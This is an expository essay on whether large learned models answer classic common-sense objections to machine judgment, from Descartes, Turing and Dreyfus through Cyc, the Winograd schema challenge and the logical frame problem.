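# Do Large Learned Models Answer the Common-Sense Objections to Machine Judgment?

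## What the objections say, and which machines they were aimed at

The common-sense objections to machine judgment are related philosophical arguments that a computer cannot decide well in ordinary, untidy situations, however good it becomes at calculation. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this since the 1950s. For much of that time, the typical AI program was a set of facts and rules written by hand. The leading systems of 2026 learn from data instead, and people disagree about how far the objections apply to them.

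Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a hundred metres away and is deciding whether to walk or drive. They should drive, even though the distance is short enough to walk, because the car has to be at the car wash. People don't mention this requirement because they don't need to. An unstated requirement that decides the right answer is called a hidden constraint.

Common sense here means the everyday knowledge that people expect of any competent adult, and the ability to use it unprompted. It includes manners, such as the unwritten rule against checking a phone during a job interview, an example Schuering and Schmid give in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). They also note that common sense has no official definition, which makes it hard to say when a machine has it. Judgment means deciding well in a particular case when no stated rule settles what to do. The car wash example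 requires a little of both, while a doctor with plenty of common sense can still misjudge a hard medical case.

### The form of the argument

Most of the objections share a skeleton:

1. Good judgment needs X.
2. Machines can only do Y.
3. Y cannot produce X.

The objections share a form: good judgment requires X, machines can only do Y, and Y cannot produce X, so machines cannot have good judgment. X may be a large stock of everyday knowledge, a sense of what is relevant, skill that its owner cannot put into words, or a stake in how things turn out. Y is usually something like following rules. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

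The premise "Y cannot produce X" is often the easiest to attack, because it claims that something is impossible, and the evidence is usually that nobody has seen how to do it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that no algorithm would work. The complaint is logically fair, but a long run of failed attempts is still some evidence, and AI research had such a run over the next two decades.

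"Machines can only do Y" raises a different problem, because "machines" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean symbolic AI, which is programs that follow explicit, sentence-like rules written by people. It can mean neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data, here called learned models. Or it can mean any machine at all. Showing that no list of rules could capture common sense would rule out symbolic AI as a route to judgment, but not learned models, since nobody gives them such a list. An argument that judgment requires a living body doesn't depend on rules, so a new way of making software doesn't answer it.

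### Descartes, Turing and Dreyfus

The oldest version dates from 1637, when Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a person. The first test is language. He argued that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but could not arrange words to reply aptly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is action. A machine might do many things better than people do, but it would fail at others, because reason is a "universal instrument" while the parts of a machine "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He thought no machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

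Descartes meant this to apply to every machine, but the reason he gave applies to devices with a separate mechanism for each thing they do, like the clockwork of his day. It has little bearing on devices that use one mechanism for everything.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up a related argument, which he called "informality of behaviour". Suppose the rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one, and a fault turns on both at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause further difficulty later. It seems impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, and Turing agreed that it is, but he rejected the inference that people therefore cannot be machines. Even if everything that runs on a complete set of rules of conduct is a machine, it doesn't follow that every machine runs on one.

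Turing then distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which the argument treats as the same. A person can be conscious of rules of conduct and act on them, as when stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as a man's squeaking when he is pinched. Turing accepted that something is a machine if and only if it is subject to such laws, so an argument built on them would be valid. But it would need the premise that people are subject to no complete set of such laws, and nobody is in a position to assert that. To show how little a failed search for these laws proves, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one.

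This distinction matters for learned models. The computer that runs one performs exact arithmetic at every step, so laws of behaviour fully govern it, but it need not contain any rule of conduct about traffic lights.

Turing also suggested building such a machine by writing a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than one for an adult's, and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing had tried this on a small scale, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

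The field mostly went the other way, and with great confidence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be capable of any work a man can do (Crease, 2019, *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*). In the same year, Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper, surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by stagnation in all of them. Dreyfus traced the trouble to programs' need for information in discrete, unambiguous pieces, which everyday situations don't provide. A bet on a horse normally depends on its age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally what matters is that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program can't finish checking every such possibility, but if it leaves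 them out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

Dreyfus's 1965 paper is unclear about how broadly he meant his objection to apply. He allowed that progress might come from "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype, and he quoted with approval the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That sounds like a neural network. But Dreyfus also maintained that a machine with this flexibility could not be a digital computer, and today's neural networks run on digital computers. If they have the flexibility he had in mind, he was wrong about the hardware but may still have been right about hand-written programs.

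By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, and Dreyfus and his brother Stuart addressed them in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They argued that symbolic AI was failing because it assumed that every domain of life has a theory, a set of elements and principles from which intelligent behaviour follows. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them without having a theory of liquids or solids. The brothers wrote that neural networks do not depend on this assumption, so by their own account their main argument against symbolic AI did not apply to networks.

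They also suspected that a network would not generalise from its examples as people do unless it had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. That may be correct, but it is a separate argument with its own premises, and the failure of symbolic AI does not support it. People who say that language models have refuted Dreyfus, or that he foresaw their limits, should say which of the two arguments they mean.

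### How a language model is made

Most of the learned models in the current debate are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how these models are built in two stages, pre-training and post-training.

Pre-training starts with an enormous body of text and computer code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

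P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good network gives "be" a high probability. The training procedure then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over the whole body of text. No one writes a rule about car washes, and the network learns about them only what helps it predict text. To produce text, the trained network picks a likely next token, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer sequence. A mechanism called attention lets it draw on all the earlier tokens.

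Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that helpful, honest and harmless answers become more likely. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer, which lets them solve multi-step problems that they could not solve in one pass. The traces are less reliable as evidence of how a model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

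### "It only predicts words"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that a language model cannot reason or judge because it predicts the next word. They had already used the label in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They find two mistakes in the inference. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for something other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, whereas natural selection shaped eagles for reproduction and they can also see.

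The mistake about post-training matters more each year. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that developers increasingly get their improvements from post-training.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, develop the point with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it and the makers then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem never to have reworked it for that purpose, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers rework them to answer questions and give advice. The paper also asks why the reductionist should stop at words, since at a lower level the model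 only multiplies numbers, and hardly anyone thinks the description should stop there.

Their other main argument seems weaker. They argue that "next-token prediction" does not explain why a model trained on baseball knows about pitchers and one trained on baking does not. A reductionist can reply that the two models learned to predict different texts. Even the Play-Doh argument establishes only what a model is for, and a model can be bad at what it is for. Exposing the fallacy removes a quick argument that models cannot judge, but finding out whether they can requires studying trained models.

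### What models can do, and what that is evidence of

Large learned models appear to be capable of a great deal. Millière and Buckner report that the leading models converse fluently on virtually any topic, reliably pass short versions of Turing's test, and match or beat people on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperform humans in all of them except problem solving. That exception is now harder to defend, because models do well at competition mathematics that requires step-by-step proofs. According to heise online, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February, described performance as uneven, with failures at counting objects and reasoning about physical space. Models have improved since, so by late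 2026 these accounts are better read as a minimum for what the best systems can do than as a list of their limits.

None of this shows directly that a model has judgment. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is supposed to reveal. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each remark in a giant table of all possible exchanges. It performs excellently but has no competence. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only so much.

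A more realistic worry is that models do well on cases close to their training examples and badly elsewhere. Their training data may have included the test questions, or they may rely on a shortcut, a surface cue that usually goes with the right answer. For example, a system could choose between "is" and "are" by matching the verb to the nearest noun. This works for most English sentences, so the system would score well on an ordinary test, but it fails on "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. Modern models generally get such sentences right, which is evidence that they don't rely on this shortcut. In the car wash example, the corresponding shortcut is "short distance, so walk". Wrong answers can also mislead, since a system may have an ability and fail a test of it for an unrelated reason.

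With these distinctions in hand, there are three possible verdicts on an objection:

- Defeated: what learned models do shows that one of its premises is false.
- Apparently defeated: models succeed where the objection predicts failure, but the success may rest on shortcuts.
- Untouched: the success, however real, does not bear on the premises.

Large learned models defeat Descartes's claim that no machine could reply aptly to whatever anyone says to it. They also defeat his reason for it, because one network with one set of weights handles baseball, baking and most other subjects. His claim about "all the occurrences of life" is at most apparently defeated, because conversation and examinations are a small and well-documented part of life. Descartes also thought that a machine which passed for a person in some tasks would still not be acting "from knowledge". If this is a claim about what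 happens inside the machine rather than a prediction of its errors, good answers alone don't count against it.

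## Common-sense knowledge: whether a machine can have enough of it

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, concluded that no computer would match a qualified human translator in the foreseeable future. He based this conclusion on a four-sentence story in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960): Little John is looking for his toy box. He finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

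"Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. When a toy box is "in the pen", readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice, except by an ad hoc trick that would fail on the next example.

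In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the things the words refer to. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will also choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

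Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked him why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

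The infinite number of facts is less of a problem than it sounds, since a machine that can compare numbers needs only one fact about the chairs and can derive the rest. The important questions are how many facts can't be derived from others, and whether a machine can derive those that can. Bar-Hillel had good evidence that nobody in 1960 knew how to proceed on either question, but that falls well short of showing that no program is imaginable.

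### Writing the knowledge down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a proposal of the kind Bar-Hillel found missing. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), first presented in 1958, described a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and use logic to reason from them. He said a program had common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

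His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from sixteen premises. Some are particular facts, such as that the car is at home and that the county is drivable. Others are general rules, such as this one, with its variables spelled out:

walkable(area) ∧ at(start, area) ∧ at(end, area) ∧ at(I, start) → can(go(start, end, walking))

In English, if I am at one place in a walkable area, I can walk to any other place in it. By chaining such rules, the program should conclude that the first step is to walk to the car.

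The general rules also deal with the infinite number of facts. McCarthy pointed out that if a county has n places, there are n(n−1)/2 sentences of the form "one can drive between A and B". For a hundred places that is 4,950 sentences, and nobody has memorised them all. A few rules and a list of places are enough to produce any of them when needed.

Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He said that a taxi might be cheaper, and that the right choice depends on the time of the flight and thousands of other things. He also asked how a machine that stored countless millions of facts would pick out the ones it needed. This is the relevance problem, and a machine could fail at it even if it had all the necessary knowledge.

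The largest attempt to write the knowledge down was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what it contained, such as that nobody eats while asleep, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Lenat thought such facts were unlikely to appear even in children's encyclopedias, because telling them to anyone would be confusing or insulting. He concluded that a machine couldn't pick them up by reading, and couldn't learn to read properly without them. He planned to have about a million written by hand, and expected that the system could then begin to learn the rest from text in the mid-1990s.

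*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the writers found what to put in. The writers took sentences like "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to see that "its" means the horse's. If "head" were "roof", "its" would mean the barn's. The reader must know that horses have heads and barns don't. A writer would generalise this to animals, then add that an animal has only one head, that two animals don't share one, that an animal keeps the same head for life, and that the head faces forward. All of these hold only by default, since there are exceptions such as two-headed calves.

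General rules also saved Cyc's team a great deal of work. One rule about the biological family tree covered the fact that a moose is not a mouse, along with the same fact for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Writing these facts separately would have taken around a hundred million statements. Even so, by 2023 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions.

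Cyc's results were modest, though it found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one case in which Cyc used a chart showing that two people had once sat side by side to infer that they knew each other, and flagged possible insider trading. But the takeoff in learning never came. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the cost at $200 million, finds no evidence of general intelligence, and notes that the company's secrecy made things worse.

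Cyc is fairly strong evidence that writing common sense down is a bad way to build a machine. The trouble lay at least partly in drawing conclusions from the stored knowledge. Lenat disclosed that Cyc's general-purpose reasoner, which could in principle draw any valid conclusion from everything stored, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners instead. The stock of knowledge kept growing, so storage doesn't seem to have been what stopped Cyc, though it is often cited as proof that common sense is too big to write down.

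### Dreyfus's stronger claim

Hubert Dreyfus thought the whole approach rested on a mistake about what common sense is. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture at the University of Houston, blamed the failure of symbolic AI on "the commonsense knowledge problem". In his view common sense is mostly know-how, like that of the child in his 1988 paper who handles liquids competently without a theory of them. If so, a longer list of facts will not help. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* illustrates the contrast with strawberries. One could try to write rules for recognising them (red, dimpled, a bit conical), or show a machine many strawberries until it learns to recognise them.

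Cyc offers some support for this. Its builders conceded that English may be unable to express how to use a can opener. Exceptions are also awkward, since the rule that you can see people's noses but not their hearts is false during heart surgery and in total darkness. Lenat handled this by filing each assertion under the contexts where it holds, and by 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. But people mostly recognise what situation they are in without consulting a description of it. A follower of Dreyfus will say that this recognition is the common sense, and that Cyc's writers were supplying it themselves.

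However, the knowledge that playpens are bigger than toy boxes looks like a fact that can be stated in one line. Dreyfus's claim is plausible for pouring tea but much less so for Bar-Hillel's sentence. Common sense probably includes both skills and facts, and the dispute is about which matters more.

### The Winograd schema challenge

Lenat had a second reason for writing the knowledge by hand. He gave this pair of sentences:

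- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

In the first, "they" means the police, and in the second it means the demonstrators. Lenat asserted that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions, although anyone who knows a few things about police and demonstrators can answer them easily.

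In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned sentences of this kind into a test, the Winograd schema challenge. They named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair about city councillors in the 1970s. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or short phrase, and the change reverses the answer. This blocks many shortcuts, because a program that always picks the nearest noun, or always picks the subject, gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. The three researchers hoped that only a system that thought about the situation would do much better.

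For some years programs did little better than chance. Then researchers found a simple way to use language models. Replace "they" with each candidate in turn, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two results:

P(… because *the police* feared violence) against P(… because *the demonstrators* feared violence)

The more probable version is the answer. Larger models did better, and by 2019 models trained further on tens of thousands of similar sentences got about 90 percent of the test right.

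Either statistics had produced some common sense, or the test could be passed without it. Most of the test's designers took the second view. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2023 retrospective by Davis, Morgenstern and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this solved common-sense reasoning. One reason a model might pass without common sense is that many items contain a giveaway. "Advocated violence" appears with "demonstrators" in newspapers more often than with "police", so a model could match the phrases and ignore the arrest. Another reason is that the extra training may teach the style of the test. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both twins right, and removed the benefit of the extra training. Popular language models of the time then performed at chance.

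That is good evidence that the 2019 scores overstated what those models could do. It has little bearing on the models of 2026, which are far more capable and routinely resolve ordinary pronouns in conversation. But the original items are no use for testing these models, because the items and their answers have been online for over a decade.

### Whose common sense is on the answer key?

Another criticism applies to nearly all such tests, including those without giveaways. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) argue in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that test designers who use a single answer key assume everyone shares the same common sense, and they provide evidence that people don't. They cite audits in which other people relabelled the items and contradicted up to a quarter of the "correct" labels.

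Their alternative needs no answer key. The data came from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, who each rated 50 short statements from a pool of 4,407. For each statement, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. A person's consensus score C is how often their own opinion matched the majority's, and their awareness score A is how often they correctly predicted the majority's opinion. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(C × A), so it is high only when both scores are high. Nguyen and colleagues put the same questions to 35 language models and scored them the same way.

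The median person scored 79.4 percent, which shows a good deal of disagreement among people. The models averaged 71.9 percent, and 25 of the 35 fell below the human median. The best was Mixtral-8x22B, an openly available model from 2024, which scored 82.3 percent, higher than 64.5 percent of the people. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored only 75.7 percent. A model's score had no significant correlation with how much users liked its answers in side-by-side comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a simulated population, reading a 90 percent probability of "yes" as 90 percent of people agreeing. They then compared how commonsensical each statement was in the simulated and real populations. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample.

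This result does not seem to show that GPT-5 has less common sense than the average American, because almost a third of the statements are aphorisms or come from political campaign emails. One says that philosophy is "properly home sickness". Another is "Eighty percent of success is showing up", where 12 of 21 people agreed, so a model that disagreed lost a point even though nine people had also disagreed. Almost all the models did significantly better when the scoring covered only factual statements or statements about the physical world. GPT-5 was also better at predicting the majority opinion (79.6 percent) than at agreeing with it (71.9 percent), which suggests that it sometimes disagreed with a majority opinion it could predict.

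The study does establish that high scores against a single answer key partly measure agreement with whoever wrote the key. That weakens much of the benchmark evidence in favour of models. It doesn't show that models lack the uncontested common sense people expect of any competent adult, which clearly includes the knowledge in Bar-Hillel's playpen example.

### Having the knowledge and using it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thinks that they lack the uncontested part of common-sense knowledge too. In 2023 he and Lenat reported that ChatGPT had told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, which Davis and Marcus wrote around the end of 2024, describes newer mistakes. One model's answers implied that an astronaut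 on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. Davis and Marcus concede that developers can fix any one example, but say that new ones keep appearing because nobody has found a general solution.

Collections of mistakes like these show that failures exist, but not how common they are. The essay's better evidence comes from an experiment at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, which gave AI agents 175 tasks resembling office work. The best agent completed 24 percent. In one failure, the agent was supposed to write some answers to a file called "answer.docx", but it filled the file with plain text, which is not the format of a Word document. In another, a simulated colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent treated the task as finished.

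The agent in the first case very probably had the relevant knowledge. Any leading model of 2024 would have answered correctly if asked what kind of file ends in ".docx". The agent didn't use this knowledge because the question wasn't in its instructions. The Romeo case is similar, in that ChatGPT had just produced the premise it needed.

The distinction between having knowledge and recognizing when it is relevant matters for nearly all the evidence above. Winograd items identify the pronoun to resolve, and survey questions state the claim to judge. Such tests show whether a model has a piece of knowledge, but in ordinary life it would have to recognize what is relevant without these cues. The car wash question is hard because it doesn't mention that the car has to be there. McCarthy's definition already included the ability to use knowledge without such cues, since his program had to draw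 the consequences automatically.

The particular mistakes Marcus cites are poor evidence about the models of 2026, since they come from systems that are two or more years old and newer models may have trained on the published examples. Davis and Marcus also predicted that agents would not work well until there was major progress in common sense. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so either the progress has happened or agents needed less of it than Davis and Marcus thought. Software is a favourable case, however, because a program built on a wrong assumption often crashes or fails a test, and the agent gets another chance. An agent that misunderstands a colleague's request may get no error message. The claim that models lack common-sense knowledge now looks mistaken, but it is still an open question whether they reliably use that knowledge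 unprompted, and answering it needs experiments designed for the purpose.

### Two verdicts

Learned models refute the claim that a machine cannot acquire common-sense knowledge. They acquire it without people supplying it explicitly, which Bar-Hillel and Lenat both assumed would be necessary. Lenat was right that hardly anyone writes down that playpens are bigger than toy boxes. But people write a great deal that would be strange if such facts were false, about putting toys in playpens and pens in pockets, and a network that has learned the relative sizes will predict this text better than one that hasn't. Weaver was closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, because the words around "pen" do settle its meaning for a system that has already learned from a vast number of other sentences.

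The worry that shortcuts explain a model's success, as they may for the Winograd scores, is serious for a fixed set of a few hundred test items. It is much less serious for a system that handles new sentences on almost any everyday subject, because no small set of surface cues would cover them. Bar-Hillel's claim was also about what a computer could be made to do with a sentence, so a computer that does it refutes him. Models surely still lack some of what a competent adult knows, particularly about things that people rarely write about.

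The success of learned models doesn't refute Dreyfus's claim that common sense is not a body of facts. Models learned common sense from sentences, but this doesn't show that it consists of sentences, because training produced a very large set of numerical weights that nobody has turned back into a list like Cyc's. If anything, learning from examples succeeded where the list failed, which is roughly what the Dreyfus brothers' argument would lead one to expect. This success also means that the claim gives no reason to think a learned model can't have common sense. To argue that it can't, Dreyfus needs his separate argument about bodies and needs, or some reason to think that the know-how involved in pouring tea can't be learned from data.

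## The frame problem in logic: what stays the same when something changes

A program with all the common-sense knowledge it needs must still keep that knowledge up to date as things happen. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that someone who looks up a person's phone number and dials it will end up talking to that person. The proof failed because none of their premises ruled out the caller losing the telephone while looking up the number. They could add a premise that people who have a telephone still have it after using a phone book, but they would need similar premises for almost everything else that using a phone book doesn't affect, a difficulty they called the frame problem.

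The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one about painting an object and one about moving it:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Suppose a red chair is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden. The two rules imply only that the chair is in the garden, because they leave open the possibility that moving it changed its colour. To close this gap, the programmer has to add a "frame axiom", which is a statement of something that an action does not do:

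If the colour of x is c before Move(x, p), it is still c afterwards.

Painting needs a similar axiom saying that it doesn't affect position. With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs a frame axiom, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For 20 actions and 50 properties, that is 1,000 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 pairs need a rule about what changes, and the other 960 need a frame axiom. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) gives a worst case of 2 × M × N axioms, or 2,000 here, because a true-or-false property may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

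### The law of inertia

An obvious way to avoid the list is to assume that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Researchers call this assumption the common-sense law of inertia. It is easy to state in English, but ordinary logic can't express it.

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a program has the rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and is then told that someone has moved a blue chair into a pot of paint. Adding the premise that the paint changed the chair's colour doesn't withdraw the conclusion that the chair is still blue, but only produces a contradiction. The programmer could write this exception into the rule, but there will always be others that nobody has thought of. The program would also have to prove that none of the listed exceptions applied before it could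 conclude that the chair had kept its colour.

In the 1980s researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's version used a label, Ab, for abnormal cases:

R₀(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → R₁(x)

In English, if x has property R before an action and nothing abnormal happens to it, x still has R afterwards. The logic then rules out any possible course of events that contains an unnecessary abnormality.

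Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails on a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. The rules are that loading a gun makes it loaded and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him. In the obvious outcome, the gun stays loaded and the man dies, and the only abnormality is that he does not stay alive through the shot. But there is another outcome in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. This also contains just one abnormality, and it is needed, because without it he would have died. Nothing in the logic favors either outcome, so all that follows is that the man ends up alive or dead.

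One repair is to prefer outcomes in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the correct result that the man dies. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference is not always right, because if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained, fairly it seems, that the logic was no longer adding much, because somebody had to work out the right preference separately and then find an axiom to match it.

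### One axiom per property

In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter published a simpler solution, which doesn't need a nonmonotonic logic. For each property, the programmer writes one axiom that covers everything that can change it. Soutchanski gives the one for colour. If a is the action, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after it, the axiom comes to this:

colour₁(x) = c ↔ [a = paint(x, c)] ∨ [colour₀(x) = c ∧ ∀d ≠ c: a ≠ paint(x, d)]

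In English, an object has a certain colour after an action if and only if the action was painting it that colour, or it already had that colour and the action wasn't painting it a different one. This is a successor state axiom. The chair is still blue after being moved to the garden, because it was blue before and moving it isn't painting it. The axiom also implies that the chair stays blue when someone opens a door, turns on a light or elects a new prime minister, without mentioning any of those actions. A similar axiom for whether the gun is loaded would list loading and unloading but not waiting, so a loaded gun would stay loaded during the wait.

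Reiter's method also uses one axiom per action to state when it is possible. For 20 actions and 50 properties, this makes 70 axioms instead of 2,000, not counting some routine ones stating that the actions are distinct from one another. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in *Actions* that the axioms don't become very long either, because relatively few actions affect any given property.

The method depends on the completeness assumption that the programmer has listed every way each property can change. Someone who later thinks of the pot of paint must edit the axiom for colour, so a person in effect does the revising that monotonic logic couldn't. Reiter described the solution as working "sometimes", since it covers only simple actions with definite effects, done one at a time, and the programmer must spell out any indirect effects in advance. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus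 to Fluent Calculus*, adds that the solution solves the problem of representing what stays the same but not the problem of inferring it. A program may still have to work through its unchanged facts one by one after every action.

Nonmonotonic logic also recovered. In 1980 Reiter proposed a rule that lets a program conclude that something is still true if it was true before and nothing known contradicts it. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes how this rule fell under suspicion after the Yale shooting problem, although Hanks and McDermott had not tested that particular rule. Better software later made it practical, and by 2001 a program based on it could check whether the Space Shuttle would still be able to manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch on the Shuttle had indirect effects, which the rule handled more easily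 than successor state axioms would have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". That conclusion is reasonable for a system like the Shuttle's, whose engineers could list what causes what. It is less reassuring for a household robot, because nobody has such a list for a kitchen.

### Fridgeons

The law of inertia relies on most things staying the same when something happens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that whether they do depends on which properties one counts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe.

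Logicians can describe this in a single short axiom, so it doesn't bring back the long list. Fodor argued that inertia is a good assumption only for the right properties, and that nobody had explained why colour is one and being a fridgeon is not. Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about prediction in 1954. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald that people have found to be green so far is also grue, so the evidence that emeralds will stay green seems to support equally well the prediction that they will stay grue, and so look blue after t.

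Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote Fodor as wanting a formal distinction between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones". This may be too much to ask. Selling a house changes the owner of every brick in it without touching any of them, and people have good reasons to keep track of who owns what. A rule that excluded fridgeons (Fodor's name for all particles whenever his fridge is on) because being one has nothing to do with the particle itself would also exclude ownership.

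In a symbolic program, the programmer decides which properties to include. A learned model picks up whatever properties help it predict text, and people constantly write about colour, position and ownership but hardly ever about fridgeons. Learning therefore does select properties, but mostly the ones people had already chosen.

Learning doesn't justify choosing "green" over "grue", because observations from before t fit both equally well. Something else must favour "green", such as the words people use or the kinds of pattern a network learns most easily. People can't fully justify their preference for "green" either, so Fodor's question, though a real problem in philosophy, gives no particular reason to doubt machines.

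### What learned models do instead

Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem also arises for neural networks. Nobody has to write axioms for a network, so the problem becomes whether the model, after an action, updates what the action changed and leaves the rest alone. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates a smooth video of a falling cup but lets the cup pass through a solid table. The paper suggests using explicit rules or a simulator to check for such errors, which tests only part of common sense.

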